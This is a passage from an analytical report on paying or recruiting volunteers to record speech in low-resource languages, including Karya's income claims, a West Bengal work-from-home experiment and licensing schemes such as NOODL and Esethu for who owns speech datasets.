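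Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the whole campaign. Including recordings from earlier releases, the collection now has 34.8 hours of scripted speech and 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech. Volunteers have validated 30.5 hours of the scripted speech but only 5.2 hours of the spontaneous speech.

| Common Voice collection | Hours recorded | Hours validated | Share validated |
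|---|---|---|---|
| Puno Quechua, scripted | 34.8 | 30.5 | 88% |
| Catalan, scripted | 3,891 | 3,360 | 86% |
| English, scripted | 3,766 | 2,752 | 73% |
| Pashto | 2,769 | 976 | 35% |
| Spanish, scripted | 2,275 | 593 | 26% |
| Puno Quechua, spontaneous | 35.3 | 5.2 | 15% |

Huaman and colleagues attribute the shortfall in spontaneous speech to low literacy in Quechua. Schools in Puno teach almost entirely in Spanish, so most speakers can't write Quechua, and someone has to transcribe each clip before anyone can check it. The amount of labour must matter too. At the Bambara rate of about 30 hours of work per hour of audio, transcribing the remaining 30 hours would take around 900 hours, more than five months of full-time work, which is a lot to ask in return for a certificate.

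Volunteers have validated only about a quarter of the Spanish recordings, according to Mozilla Common Voice. Literacy can't explain this, since millions of people read Spanish easily. Some of the rest may have failed validation, but much of it is probably waiting for someone to listen. Checking strangers' clips is more repetitive than recording your own voice, which is quick and personal. Mozilla Common Voice reported in June 2026 that about 25% of all scripted audio and 40% of spontaneous audio still needed validation.

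Pay doesn't guarantee that transcription gets done either. The Ghanaian project paid its transcribers but transcribed only a tenth of its audio. However, a project with money can decide to spend more on transcription, while an organiser of volunteers can only ask people to do more.

Software can now fill part of the gap. Huaman and colleagues used Meta's Omnilingual ASR, a speech recogniser, to write rough transcripts for the 30 hours. Adding these to the training data cut their best model's word error rate on spontaneous speech from 13.6% to 3.2%. But the test contained only 16 minutes of audio, and the same model's error rate was 27% on clips from radio and social media. A native speaker still had to transcribe those clips accurately before anyone could measure the errors.

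### What free recordings cost

Recording volunteers can cost more than paying speakers. Ayrapetyan, Kostandian and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tried both approaches in Armenian in *Methods to Increase the Amount of Data for Speech Recognition*. They held volunteer events at Armenia's two largest universities, offering certificates and custom merchandise, and collected about 48 hours of speech. The merchandise cost $1,000, and the events took a month of a manager's time. They then paid people on Toloka, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read magazine texts, and collected 69 hours for about $150 and a month of an engineer's time. They concluded that paid recording offers the best balance of cost and quality.

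That bill was so small because readers earned only a little over $2 for each accepted hour of speech. If they worked at the Kenyan pace, that was about a dollar for each hour of work. But paying a decent rate would still have cost less per hour of speech than the merchandise did. At the Kenyan rate of $15, the 69 hours would have cost a little over $1,000, roughly what the merchandise cost for 48 hours. The volunteers also validated 47 hours of clips, whereas software checked the paid recordings. Ayrapetyan and colleagues still thought the events were probably the most sustainable way to grow the dataset, because the events introduced people who might contribute again.

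Volunteers can also lose income, which project budgets don't record. A student in Yerevan can spend an afternoon reading aloud between lectures, but a trader would lose sales and is less likely to take part, so the recogniser will be trained on less speech from people like her. This is a strong reason to pay speakers, but pay alone isn't enough to bring in poorer people. Nearly two thirds of the paid contributors in Kenya had been to college or university.

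Unpaid recordings also help companies build products. NVIDIA trained its Armenian model on the volunteers' recordings and released it under a licence that permits commercial use, and Meta trained Omnilingual ASR on Common Voice. Both companies gave the models away, and the volunteers had agreed to a licence that lets anyone use their recordings this way, whereas the Māori speakers in Whisper's training data never did. Even so, a company can save a lot of money by using work that a volunteer thought of as a gift to her language. Keren and colleagues report that Meta's community partners said large companies should fund open language data as well as use it.

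Some teams decide against using volunteers because of the amount of work involved. Maltais and colleagues chose not to rely on unpaid recordings in Nigeria because the collection was large, with more than 250 speakers. They also left room for contributors to negotiate.

### Paying villagers, slum residents and students to read Marathi

In 2020 most Indian speech collection relied on university students, who are easy to reach and already own phones. In *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers*, Abraham, Goel and colleagues (2020) tested whether poorer people could do the same work for the same pay. They recruited 12 Marathi speakers from Amale, a tribal village without mobile signal, and 12 from a slum in the city of Kolhapur, where most families had a member with leprosy. They also recruited 12 Marathi-speaking women who were studying engineering in Mumbai.

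Participants had two weeks to read the same 3,000 sentences from children's stories. The researchers lent smartphones and earphones to the two poorer groups, none of whom owned a smartphone. Their app worked offline and used hand-drawn buttons, and a short video explained the task. Each person earned one rupee a sentence, or 3,000 rupees (about $45) in total. Families below the poverty line lived on less than 27,000 rupees a year, so the payment was more than a tenth of a poor family's annual income.

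The pay was also good for the time the work took. Abraham and colleagues compared it with the minimum wage for two weeks of eight-hour days, which came to 2,814 rupees, but reading the sentences takes much less time than that. Although they didn't record people's hours, even at a full minute per sentence the job would take 50 hours and pay 60 rupees an hour, more than double the minimum wage of about 25.

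The cost to the researchers was also modest, at about $1,600 in pay for all 36 people and up to $1,200 more for the 24 borrowed phones. They collected 109 hours of speech, so they paid speakers about $15 per hour of audio, almost exactly what the Kenyan and Nigerian projects paid several years later.

No good Marathi speech recogniser existed, so Abraham and colleagues adapted a Hindi system and judged the recordings by how many clips it could match to the sentence on the screen. At first it matched 68% of the students' clips, 64% of the villagers' and 65% of the slum residents'. After they trained it on some of the new recordings, it matched 71%, 82% and 77%. The two poorer groups supplied about two thirds of the clips, which gave the system more practice with speech like theirs, so their higher later scores don't show that they read better. The measure was also too strict, since about a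 quarter of the failed clips that the researchers examined contained no mistake. Still, the three groups' recordings seem to have been of similar quality.

The groups differed more in interviews. People in Amale and Kolhapur enjoyed the stories, helped each other with the phones, and often talked about pride in Marathi. One unemployed man told the researchers, "Now, you are giving us money so you can learn Marathi." Most of the students called the work boring, and the only one who spoke of pride came from a rural community.

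The study paid everyone the same, so it can't show whether people would have recorded for free or whether payment changed how carefully they read. It did show that poor people with no experience of smartphones could produce usable recordings. That was reasonable to doubt in 2020 but is now largely settled, because paid projects have recorded thousands of people in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria. Manu Chopra, one of the researchers, went on to run Karya. Navana Tech's *Marathi Data Description* lists about 99 hours of the study's Marathi recordings, from 31 speakers, as material for a 2021 speech recognition challenge.

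### Can a small payment put people off?

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors could weaken people's willingness to give. Economists call this crowding out. Someone who would gladly do a favour may lose interest if it becomes a badly paid job.

The best-known experiments on small payments are in Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). In one, they gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question test and a flat fee for turning up. Students who earned nothing extra averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged only 23.1, while those who earned one shekel averaged 34.7. Raising the rate to three shekels made no further difference.

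Gneezy and Rustichini also studied pairs of teenagers who went door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs to whom the researchers paid 1% of their total collected 154, and pairs paid 10% collected 219. Gneezy and Rustichini think that any offer of money makes people see the task as a transaction and judge whether the pay is worth the trouble.

Organisers may not expect a small payment to make people do worse. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn a shekel for each correct answer and could give a tenth of it to the person taking the test. Forty-six chose to pay, although the unpaid group had done better than the group paid that amount.

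The evidence isn't very strong. If small payments had no effect, gaps as large as those between the unpaid and lowest-paid groups would still turn up nearly one time in ten. Much of the gap also came from students who hardly tried. Without those who got fewer than 16 answers right, the averages were 33.1 for no pay and 30.7 for the lowest pay, and the difference was no longer significant. If speakers behave the same way, a token payment would mostly lead people to drop out, and the clips from those who stayed would be nearly as good as those from unpaid volunteers.

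Nobody seems to have tested crowding out on speech data by randomly offering some speakers money and others none. The nearest evidence is mixed. In the Cameroon camp, most contributions stopped when the final payments did, which fits crowding out, but there was no unpaid group and people may simply have finished the job. In Armenia, very low pay brought in plenty of recordings, though from people who had come to Toloka looking for paid tasks. In Amale and Kolhapur, people felt proud of their language while earning good money for reading it.

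*Creating a Live, Public Short Message Service Corpus* (2011) reports that an emailed appeal to language researchers for unpaid donations of text messages drew only five contributions, far fewer than the paid methods did. The sms4science project, however, collected many messages from volunteers. Publicity accounted for part of the difference and may also help explain the success of the Pashto campaign.

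If crowding out applies to speech, it is an argument against token payments, not proper pay. In the Haifa experiment, students who earned a shekel per answer did better than unpaid students. A dollar for an afternoon's recording might be the worst choice, because speakers would then see the recording as a job that pays too little instead of a gift.

### How Meta paid speakers, and its caution about pay

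In November 2025, Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which recognises speech in more than 1,600 languages. Keren and colleagues at Meta write that payment should not be seen as "a panacea", because some communities may prefer to volunteer and others may feel financial pressure to contribute. They saw no sign of such pressure in their own project.

Meta paid its speakers through local organisations, which recruited them, often in remote places. It aimed to record ten people per language, for an hour each, in 350 to 400 languages. Speakers could choose from more than 1,500 questions and skip any they disliked. Some weren't comfortable writing their language, so the project hired others to do it. Typists took down the words on site, or someone wrote them out by hand for others to type up later.

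Keren and colleagues don't say how much the speakers earned, so it is difficult to judge whether the pay was fair or hard to refuse. Meta also dealt with the speakers through contractors and local organisations, and someone who feels pressured is unlikely to tell whoever is paying them. The finding of no pressure is therefore weak evidence. The experiments on undue inducement are more reassuring, though none involved speech.

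Some communities prefer that speakers volunteer, but it matters who expresses that preference. A council member with a salary may feel strongly that nobody should sell the language, while a neighbour without one would like to be paid for an afternoon of recording. If the council decides for both of them, the neighbour loses most.

### When each choice is defensible

Asking for volunteers seems fair when each person gives a few minutes, when speakers of the language run the campaign, and when contributors know that companies may use the recordings for free. Most of Common Voice's Catalan and Pashto contributors probably meet these conditions, as do the Māori speakers who recorded 300 hours in ten days for their own broadcaster. Asking for volunteers is much harder to defend when a funded outside institution sets a quota of several hours per person, or when everyone except the speakers is paid.

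Paying is the better default for longer work, provided the money covers all of a person's time at a decent local rate and she can say no without consequences. A project that can't afford this should ask for less time instead of offering a token wage. Certificates and small vouchers are fine as thanks, but they shouldn't replace wages when the work takes days.

Contributors can also choose for themselves. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of how much language models know in different languages, let people who supplied exam questions take either money or co-authorship. Pay started at $150, for 300 questions at 50 cents each. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), which grew out of a project with queer speakers, also treats the choice between pay and authorship as personal. A speech project could offer each person cash, a donation to the local school, or nothing. It would have to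 ask in private, because a person who takes the cash in front of her neighbours may look greedy.

Projects can also set different terms for different jobs. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) describes a project on three Kenyan languages that gave contributors small stipends and paid monthly salaries to the fluent speakers who recruited them and corrected their work. Volunteer projects could also set terms by job. In Puno, the organisers could keep asking people to talk for free, but pay the few who can write Quechua for the 900 hours of typing.

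## Does paid speech work raise incomes?

Someone who earns $15 for recording an hour of speech is $15 better off if she would have earned nothing else in that time. For a lasting rise in income, the work has to reach people who have few other earnings, and it has to keep coming month after month. The best evidence on whether such people will take the work comes from an experiment in India that randomised who received an offer. Evidence on how much work follows comes mostly from Karya, the Indian organisation whose app the experiment used.

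### A month of recording in West Bengal

Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025), in *Bringing Work Home*, studied women from 1,670 households in and around Kolkata, starting in April 2022. All the women were outside the labour force, could read Bangla or Hindi, and had access to an Android smartphone. Recruiters didn't mention a job, so that women looking for work would be no more likely than others to join. The average woman was 30, nearly all were married, and 69% had never worked for pay. Only 36% said they would have the final say over taking a job. For most of the others, the husband would decide.

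The women recorded speech to train speech recognisers. Each received 1,000 tasks a week for four weeks, and unfinished tasks expired after seven days. In each batch, 700 tasks were phone commands to read aloud, such as a request to set an alarm. Another 150 were sentences to read backwards, which the researchers added because they demand concentration. A further 140 involved finding a particular sentence in a paragraph and reading it out, and the last ten were open questions. Validators scored every recording, and Karya paid up to one rupee a task depending on the score. A woman who did every task perfectly earned 4,000 rupees, or about $50, around a third of the average household's monthly income.

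Researchers randomly assigned 420 of the women to a comparison group that received no offer. The other 1,250 each received one of five offers, all with the same tasks and piece rate. The offers differed in where a woman could work, whether she chose her own hours, and whether her children could be beside her.

| Offer | Women offered it | Children allowed nearby | Share who started work |
|---|---|---|---|
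| Office in the neighbourhood | 415 | No | 14.6% |
| Home, in a fixed three-hour slot | 210 | No | 29.2% |
| Home, at any hour | 209 | No | 28.6% |
| Home, in a fixed three-hour slot | 208 | Yes | 45.6% |
| Home, at any hour | 208 | Yes | 47.9% |

The most flexible job attracted more than three times as many women as the office job, even though the offices had only female staff and the researchers paid for transport. Working from home accounted for about half of the difference, and being able to look after children while working accounted for the rest. Letting women choose their own hours had no measurable effect on whether they started.

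In the offers that barred children, Karya withheld payment for any recording that included a child's voice. In West Bengal this rule, which many speech projects would regard as ordinary audio quality control, cut the number of women who started flexible home work by about 40%. A project short of women's voices might therefore gain more by tolerating some household noise than by raising its rates.

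A related experiment supports that guess. On her website, Ho summarises a study with Jalota of 3,200 married women in Mumbai who weren't working. Of the women offered digital work from home, 56% started it, compared with 27% of those offered work in a women-only office within five minutes' walk, where they could bring their children. Wages high enough to double a household's income raised take-up by only eight percentage points. In a parallel experiment, husbands responded more to wages and didn't care where the job was.

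These results also show how easily an employer could underpay such women. Someone who will take almost any wage to work at home is in a weak position to ask for more, and Ho and colleagues point out that firms could probably pay less to make up for slower work at home. That is a good reason to set a minimum hourly rate instead of paying whatever people will accept.

### What working from home cost the women

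Comparing women who chose office work with women who chose home work would confuse the effect of the workplace with differences between the women. So Ho and colleagues waited until women had accepted or refused their job offers, then unexpectedly let a random half of those with the less flexible jobs switch to the most flexible one. They could then compare women who had all been willing to work in an office, some of whom now worked there and some at home.

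The women at home took about 20% longer on each task and were 4% less accurate. Accuracy fell mostly on the harder tasks and barely changed on the simple sentences. Interruptions seem to explain much of the gap. Stretches of uninterrupted work were about ten minutes shorter at home, and women worked more slowly and made more mistakes at the start of each stretch. Women who were willing to work only from home did about as well as those who were also willing to work in an office, so flexibility didn't attract worse workers.

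Under a piece rate, slower work lowers hourly pay. In the office, a task took about 25 seconds, so the full 4,000 tasks took 28 hours and paid 143 rupees (about $1.80) an hour. At home, a task took about 30 seconds, so the same tasks took more than 33 hours and paid 119 rupees ($1.50) an hour. These are upper limits, because Karya paid less than a rupee for imperfect recordings. The slowest 5% of women needed twelve hours or more for a week's tasks, so they earned no more than 83 rupees an hour.

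It is less clear who pays for the lost accuracy. If the employer can spot mistakes cheaply, it can deduct them from the worker's pay. But many data firms deal with errors by giving the same task to several people and keeping the most common answer, so the firm bears some of the cost by buying more answers.

Home working wasn't necessarily worse for the women, though. A woman who did her 28 hours over ten office visits, with a 35-minute round trip each time, would have spent as long in total as a woman working at home, and would also have needed someone to look after her children. The extra time spent working at home would matter more for women who live next door to an office, or who share one room with a large family and can rarely finish a task without interruption.

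### Later jobs and changes in attitude

Two to three months after the first job ended, Ho and colleagues offered every woman another month's work, again choosing the job at random. This time some of the jobs were sewing masks, making jewellery or assembling bags instead of speech work. The researchers wanted to know whether a first job at home would make women more willing to take a less convenient one.

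Women whose second job offer was less flexible than their first were modestly more likely to start the second job, by about five percentage points, than women who had received no offer in the first round. The increase was seven points among women who had never worked for pay. When the second offer was an office job, 19% of the comparison group started it, and an earlier offer of more flexible work raised that share by eight points. The earlier offer had no such effect when the first job was at least as inconvenient as the second.

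The overall result is not very secure. If the first job had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty, and slightly more often in the stricter of the two calculations. Some of the effect may come from trust in Karya. A woman whom Karya had paid on time for a month had good reason to think an office run by the same people would be safe. If trust was the cause, her experience would help her less with a different employer.

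Ho and colleagues also asked women how far they agreed with statements about the roles of men and women, such as whether earning a living is the father's job. Women who had received a job offer gave slightly less traditional answers than the comparison group. The average difference was 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a woman in the middle of the group past about 2% of the others. All of it came from women whose views had been more traditional than most at the start, who shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Their children over 12 also became a little less traditional. In the comparison group, 42% of the children interviewed said their fathers had never helped with cooking, cleaning or laundry during the month. Children of women with job offers were nine percentage points more likely to say their fathers had helped at least once.

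The job had no measurable effect on women's say in household decisions, including whether they needed permission to go out or to buy clothes. Nor did it affect how often they felt happy, worried or overwhelmed, although more of them felt they were putting their talents to use. Ho and colleagues suggest that a month of paid work is too short to change who makes decisions at home, since earlier studies that found such an effect involved permanent increases in women's income.

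### From taking a job to having an income

The experiment is strong evidence that women with no earnings will take paid speech work if they can do it at home. It is much weaker evidence about income, because Ho and colleagues set out to measure whether women worked and how well, and their main results include no estimate of the effect on the women's or their households' incomes.

The piece rate limits how much this work could have raised incomes. If every woman who started had completed every task perfectly, the most flexible offer would have brought in an average of about 1,900 rupees ($24) per woman offered it, including those who declined, and the office job less than 600 rupees ($7). Most of that would have been additional income, because few of these women had other earnings to give up. But even the full 4,000 rupees is less than 3% of the average household's yearly income, so one month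 of recording can help with a bill or a school fee but doesn't provide continuing income.

The experiment also covered only some of the people who might do speech work. All the participants were literate women, and the literacy requirement ruled out about a third of women in urban West Bengal and half in rural areas. They spoke Bangla or Hindi, which have very large numbers of speakers and more commercial demand than most minoritised languages. Because the comparison group received no offer, the later effects may come from earning money in general, and a month of paid sewing at home might have done as much.

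Karya describes the trial as finding a threefold increase in women's take-up of "formal jobs". However, the jobs were month-long, part-time gigs paid by the piece, which most people would not call formal employment.

### Karya's wages and its 25.8%

Karya started in 2017 as a Microsoft research project and became independent in 2021. It sells data to AI companies, researchers and governments, and its usual advertised rate for workers is about $5 an hour. Microsoft's *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools* describes Baby Rajaram Bokale, who grinds spices at home in Pune. Bokale earned 2,000 rupees, or about $25, for reading a story aloud in Marathi for about five hours over 11 days. The advertised rate therefore seems to refer to hours of a person's time, not hours of finished audio.

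But not every Karya project pays $5 an hour. The women in West Bengal earned at most $1.80 an hour. Karya set their rate and paid its other workers the same for the same tasks. Part of the gap comes from the slow tasks that the researchers added, but someone who read only the simple sentences would still have earned little more than $2 an hour. That is several times the minimum wage for low-paid work in India.

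By July 2026, Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 people. That is about $22 per person, or less than four and a half hours of work at $5 an hour. Some of those people probably never completed a task, so the average for those who did paid work is likely higher. At $5 an hour, Karya's total wages would cover about 880,000 hours of work, or a year of full-time employment for roughly 440 people.

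Karya also reports that it raised workers' annual income by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, and by 35% for women. It calculated these gains from what workers said they had earned before. MIT Solve's *Karya*, Karya's own entry in a competition run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the average income before Karya at $156 a year. A 25.8% gain on that is about $40 a year, or eight hours' work at $5 an hour.

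The $40 figure depends on how Karya calculated the average. Karya also reports that 72% of its workers had no income of their own beforehand, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If Karya divided everyone's total gain by everyone's total earlier income, $40 is about right. If it left out the people who started with nothing, the 25.8% gain would apply only to the remaining 28%. Their earlier incomes would average about $560, so their gain would average about $145.

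The two pages also differ on whose income rose. On Karya's website, the 25.8% is the rise in the worker's annual income, but in the competition entry it is the rise in her household's. The personal figure is almost certainly the right one. Households in the West Bengal study earned about $1,700 a year, and 25.8% of that is about $440. At $440 each, all the wages that Karya has ever paid would cover only about 10,000 people. In the entry, the gain also comes from "just a few hours of supplementary work", which fits eight hours much better than the 88 hours that $440 would take.

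Even then, the percentage depends on how accurately workers remember their earnings. People who sell vegetables, sew for neighbours or help on a relative's farm seldom keep accounts, and may leave this income out of a survey. If the true average had been $312 instead of $156, the same $40 would be a rise of 13%. Karya also has no comparison group for this figure, so it can't separate its own contribution from other causes of income changes over the year. The West Bengal experiment had a comparison group but no published income result, so neither source can be used to check the other.

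The money can still matter to the people who receive it. Bokale used hers to repair her grinder, and a neighbour bought sewing tools for a small tailoring business. The pay helped support a pharmacist in Kolhapur and her family when her husband lost his job. Karya and Microsoft, one of its main clients, chose to publish these stories, but there's no reason to doubt that $25 can pay for a grinder repair. Someone with no earnings of her own may also value $40 more than the sum suggests, because she can spend it without asking permission.

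### Why $5 an hour can mean $40 a year

The published earnings of Karya's workers vary enormously.

| Who | Earned | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone who signed up | About $22 | Since joining |
| Baby Rajaram Bokale, Pune | About $25 | 11 days |
| Average gain, on a $156 baseline | About $40 | One year |
| West Bengal women, if they did every task perfectly | About $50 | One month |
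| Darshan Sachin Tambat, a student in Sangli | $535 | Two years |
| Vamsi Priya, Andhra Pradesh | $2,762 | Several years |

Priya earned about 125 times the average. Karya attributes such gaps to how continuously people have work and whether they move on to better-paid tasks, and reports that education does not distinguish its top 1% of earners. That explanation is plausible, though people with better phones or more free time may also find it easier to get continuous work. The top 1% gained about 3.6 times their earlier income. On a baseline of $156, that would be only about $560 a year.

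The main reason for such low totals is that speech projects end. Project Vaani, which Karya worked on from 2023, set out to record the dialects of India and release them openly. Karya reports that the project ended in May 2025, after nearly 48,000 people in 33 districts had taken part. Karya had just passed 100,000 workers that month, so almost half of everyone it had ever signed up had worked on Vaani. Priya, who looked after her baby while recording in Telugu for the project, told Karya that she hoped for more opportunities.

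Speech datasets need many different speakers, which limits how much each one can earn. A recogniser has to cope with people of different ages, accents and districts, so a developer with money for 1,000 hours would usually rather record one hour from each of 1,000 people than 100 hours from each of ten. Once the dataset is large enough, the developer moves on to another language. Its engineers and app can switch from Telugu to Bhili in a few weeks, but Telugu speakers who don't know Bhili can't do the new work.

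Signing up more people doesn't raise incomes unless clients order more work. Karya paid a record $1.29 million in wages between January and July 2025. Its totals for January and July 2026 imply that it paid about $1.2 million in the first half of that year. Its pool of workers had roughly doubled, so the average payment per registered worker must have fallen by about half. A newcomer in 2026 probably had less chance of finding tasks than someone who had joined a year earlier.

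Karya's managers know about the problem, and their five-year plan includes connecting workers to continued work. They have started training people for tasks that clients need more regularly, such as transcription and judging the quality of chatbots' answers in Indian languages. Tambat and others have already moved to this work. It should help those who read and write confidently, and the average Karya worker has 11 or 12 years of schooling. It will probably do less for speakers who can't read, or whose language no chatbot company wants to test.

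Karya aims to pay $100 million in wages in India by 2030, which would average $500 for each of its present 200,000 workers. But Microsoft's article reports an earlier goal of reaching 100 million people by the same date, and the same sum would then average a dollar each. An organisation with a fixed amount of work can give many people a little or fewer people an income. The need for many different voices favours spreading the work. If the aim is to reduce poverty, it may be better to give a few thousand people regular work as validators and transcribers, and to treat recording as an occasional extra for everyone else.

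### Outside India, and where nobody is paid

Karya's income figures describe its workers in India. It has also supplied its platform to partners in Kenya and Ethiopia, run pilots in South Africa and Bangladesh, and formed a partnership to test the platform in Latin America. Its accounts of that work give no figures for what workers earned or how their incomes changed.

The Kenyan speech project gives a rough idea of how much paid speech work is likely to raise incomes in Africa. Its contributors earned an average of just under $10 in a single payment, about 8% of the monthly minimum wage for a general labourer in Nairobi. Much of that was probably money they would not otherwise have had, but one payment of that size doesn't amount to a higher income, whatever the hourly rate. Transcribers and validators had weeks of work and may have gained more. The Quechua campaign in Puno relied on volunteers,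 so it provides no evidence about incomes in Latin America.

There is no evidence on how volunteer projects in general affect incomes. Volunteers could gain indirectly, for instance if the experience led to a job in language technology, but the published accounts of the Pashto, Catalan and Armenian campaigns don't report how many did.

There is no evidence on whether scraping raises incomes either. Some developers may now earn money by building on Whisper, but nobody has traced who they are, and they may not speak the languages in the speech that OpenAI copied.

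Community-run projects might instead raise incomes by creating jobs in the community's own organisations, such as Te Hiku Media. These jobs can last much longer than a recording session, but they are few and go to people with technical or linguistic training. Ordinary contributors may earn very little. At Vavanagi's rate of 0.10 kina a sentence, someone who supplied 1,000 sentences in Hula would earn between $20 and $30, about as much as the average Karya worker. Vavanagi's account covers the language data it collected and who controls it, but not whether anyone's income rose.

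## Who owns the recordings, and who earns from them later?

The average speaker in the Kenyan project earned just under $10, once, for recordings that may stay in use for decades. A royalty would pay her again whenever someone resold or relicensed the dataset. Several organisations have promised speakers royalties or something like them. What speakers can claim depends first on who owns the recordings, and speakers usually don't own them.

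### The rights in a recorded voice

Several people can hold rights in the same clip. Copyright in a sound recording normally belongs to whoever made it. Melissa Omino, who directs CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, points out in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* that when a project records people in a village, it owns the copyright in the recording from that moment. So when the woman in Keta describes a picture of a market stall, the university owns the copyright in the clip. She may also have rights in the words she speaks. British law, for example, gives a speaker copyright in her spoken words once somebody records them, though she can sign it away. If she reads a prompt aloud, the words belong to whoever wrote the prompt.

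Under the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty of 1996, people who perform literary works or folklore also have the right to control the copying of their recorded performances. This right probably covers an elder telling a traditional story, but not someone asking a phone to set an alarm.

Privacy law covers ordinary talk as well. If someone can link a recording to a speaker, it is her personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws, such as Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019. She can ask what a project holds about her and, where it relied on her consent, withdraw that consent. But these laws don't entitle her to a share of any sale.

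None of these rights covers a language. Copyright protects a particular work and usually runs out some decades after its author dies, whereas Ewe has no author and is centuries old. Anyone who owned Ewe could presumably also stop other speakers from publishing in it. So a community that wants control over speech data has to hold the recordings itself or make a contract with whoever does.

### Signing the form, and changing your mind

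Many projects release their recordings under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse them. CC0, which Common Voice uses, waives copyright. CC BY lets anyone use the data, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. The owner can't revoke either one, so a speaker who agrees to one is agreeing to uses that nobody can list in advance.

The people asking for her agreement may not understand the terms well either. *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) quotes Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, who asked workshop participants to choose a licence for an imagined dataset. Okorie found that many people in language technology used open licences without fully understanding them. Voice cloning makes this more serious. Interviewed in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (Cullen, 2026), EM Lewis-Jong, founder of the data-sharing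 platform Mozilla Data Collective, describes how a student might sell a permanent, unlimited clone of their voice for a few hundred pounds, and platforms might then rent it out on contracts worth six or seven figures.

A speaker who changes her mind before release can have her clips deleted if the project can find them. This requires the project to keep a list matching names to clips, which is also a privacy risk. After release, the project can remove her clips from the next version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

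Once a developer has trained a model, withdrawal is close to impossible. Training makes small changes to millions or billions of numbers in response to each clip, so no one part of the model contains a given speaker's recording. As with the Māori audio in Whisper, the sure way to remove a recording's influence is to retrain the model without it. According to a talk published by the Open Source Initiative, individuals have "no realistic way" to remove their data from models. European law doesn't help much, because withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier, lawful use of the data unlawful. Projects could at least give speakers a few weeks to reconsider before release and tell them plainly that the choice becomes permanent afterwards.

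### Guardianship, and free use for some

Te Hiku Media, which kept its Māori recordings away from companies, wrote its own terms, the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Tarkowski quotes its writers as arguing that by simply making their data open source, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world". Te Hiku looks after the data for its community, which should benefit from its use. The licence is better understood as a statement of principles than as a price list, and in practice Te Hiku controls the data by holding the files.

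The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, applies similar ideas to datasets that anyone can download. ("Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for community development.) Okorie, Omino and their colleagues wrote it in consultation with African researchers and language communities. According to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, people in developing countries can use and adapt the data for free. This covers every country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income. They must share any adapted version on similar terms and only within developing countries. Everyone else must give the dataset's provider a royalty or some other benefit before using it.

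The boundary produces some odd results. According to CIPIT's summary, only people who are both citizens and residents of a developing country can use the data for free, so a Kenyan student living in Toronto would apparently not qualify. Chinese AI companies do qualify, as Tarkowski complains, because China wasn't a high-income country when he wrote in April 2026. If China's status changes, users there would have five years to comply. CIPIT also mentions limits on commercial use, but Tarkowski finds no general limit in the licence. On his reading, a Nairobi start-up could build a product on the data and sell it.

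NOODL has had little use so far. The first dataset to adopt it was DhoNam, which contains 51 hours of Dholuo read aloud by 59 people in late 2025. A second has since appeared, with 2,154 lines of Mada and French from the institute that ran the Cameroon camp. For DhoNam, community representatives learned about the licensing options in workshops and helped choose the licence. But on Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) page, the terms for rich-country users are much softer than in the licence. These users are "encouraged" to form partnerships that support, for example, scholarships or local businesses. The page lists no fee and no body to decide whether a partnership is good enough. Tarkowski, whose report the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, also thinks the benefit-sharing part needs more work.

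### Reinvestment, marketplaces and promised royalties

Under the Esethu framework, licence fees fund further recording. Lelapa AI, a South African lab, and the data company Way With Words tried it on the Vuk'uzenzele recordings, about ten hours of isiXhosa read by eight paid speakers. Under the terms in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), anyone can use the recordings for research. A company needs a separate agreement to use them commercially, and pays a fee unless it has its headquarters in Africa or Africans hold the largest share of it. A Brazilian or Chinese company would therefore pay under Esethu but not under NOODL.

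The contract reserves all proceeds for making more datasets in isiXhosa or other African languages. The eight original speakers get nothing more unless the project hires them again. The money instead pays new speakers for their work and expands the dataset.

Rajab and colleagues project that the dataset could grow from 10 hours to 893 within a year, with enough income to employ four transcribers full time. That doesn't follow from the assumptions they describe. They start with monthly licence income of 1% of what the dataset cost to make, and raise it by 20% each quarter. Over a year, that adds up to about 16% of the original cost, enough for less than two more hours of speech.

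On Mozilla Data Collective, each provider chooses its own terms. The platform opened in 2025 and is now a separate British social enterprise, with up to $10 million committed by the Mozilla Foundation. By May 2026 it had more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations, according to Mozilla Foundation (2026). A provider can share openly, vet each request, or set a price and keep all of it, while the buyer pays Mozilla Data Collective 5% on top. This fee is small, so buyers would need to spend $20 million a year on datasets for the platform to earn $1 million from it.

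All of the money from a sale goes to the provider, which may be a university or a company. Whether the speakers receive any of it depends on what the provider promised them. When paid datasets opened on 30 July 2026, the first providers were mostly businesses, according to the list in Pangeanic (2026), which is one of those providers. Only verified organisations can sell, so an elder with a box of tapes would need one to sell them for her.

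Karya promises its workers the most direct share of later earnings. According to Microsoft, they receive royalties if Karya resells the data they made, but Microsoft gives no percentage. Karya was also among the first to sell through Mozilla Data Collective, so it now has a public place to resell data.

| Arrangement | Who gets money from later use | Who decides | How a breach might come to light |
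|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Nobody | The owner, once, at release | There is almost nothing to breach |
| CC BY | Nobody | The owner, once, at release | Someone notices missing credit |
| Kaitiakitanga | The community | Te Hiku Media, as guardian | Te Hiku knows who has the files |
| NOODL | The provider, in money or in kind, from rich-country users | The provider, ideally with the community | The provider has to find out |
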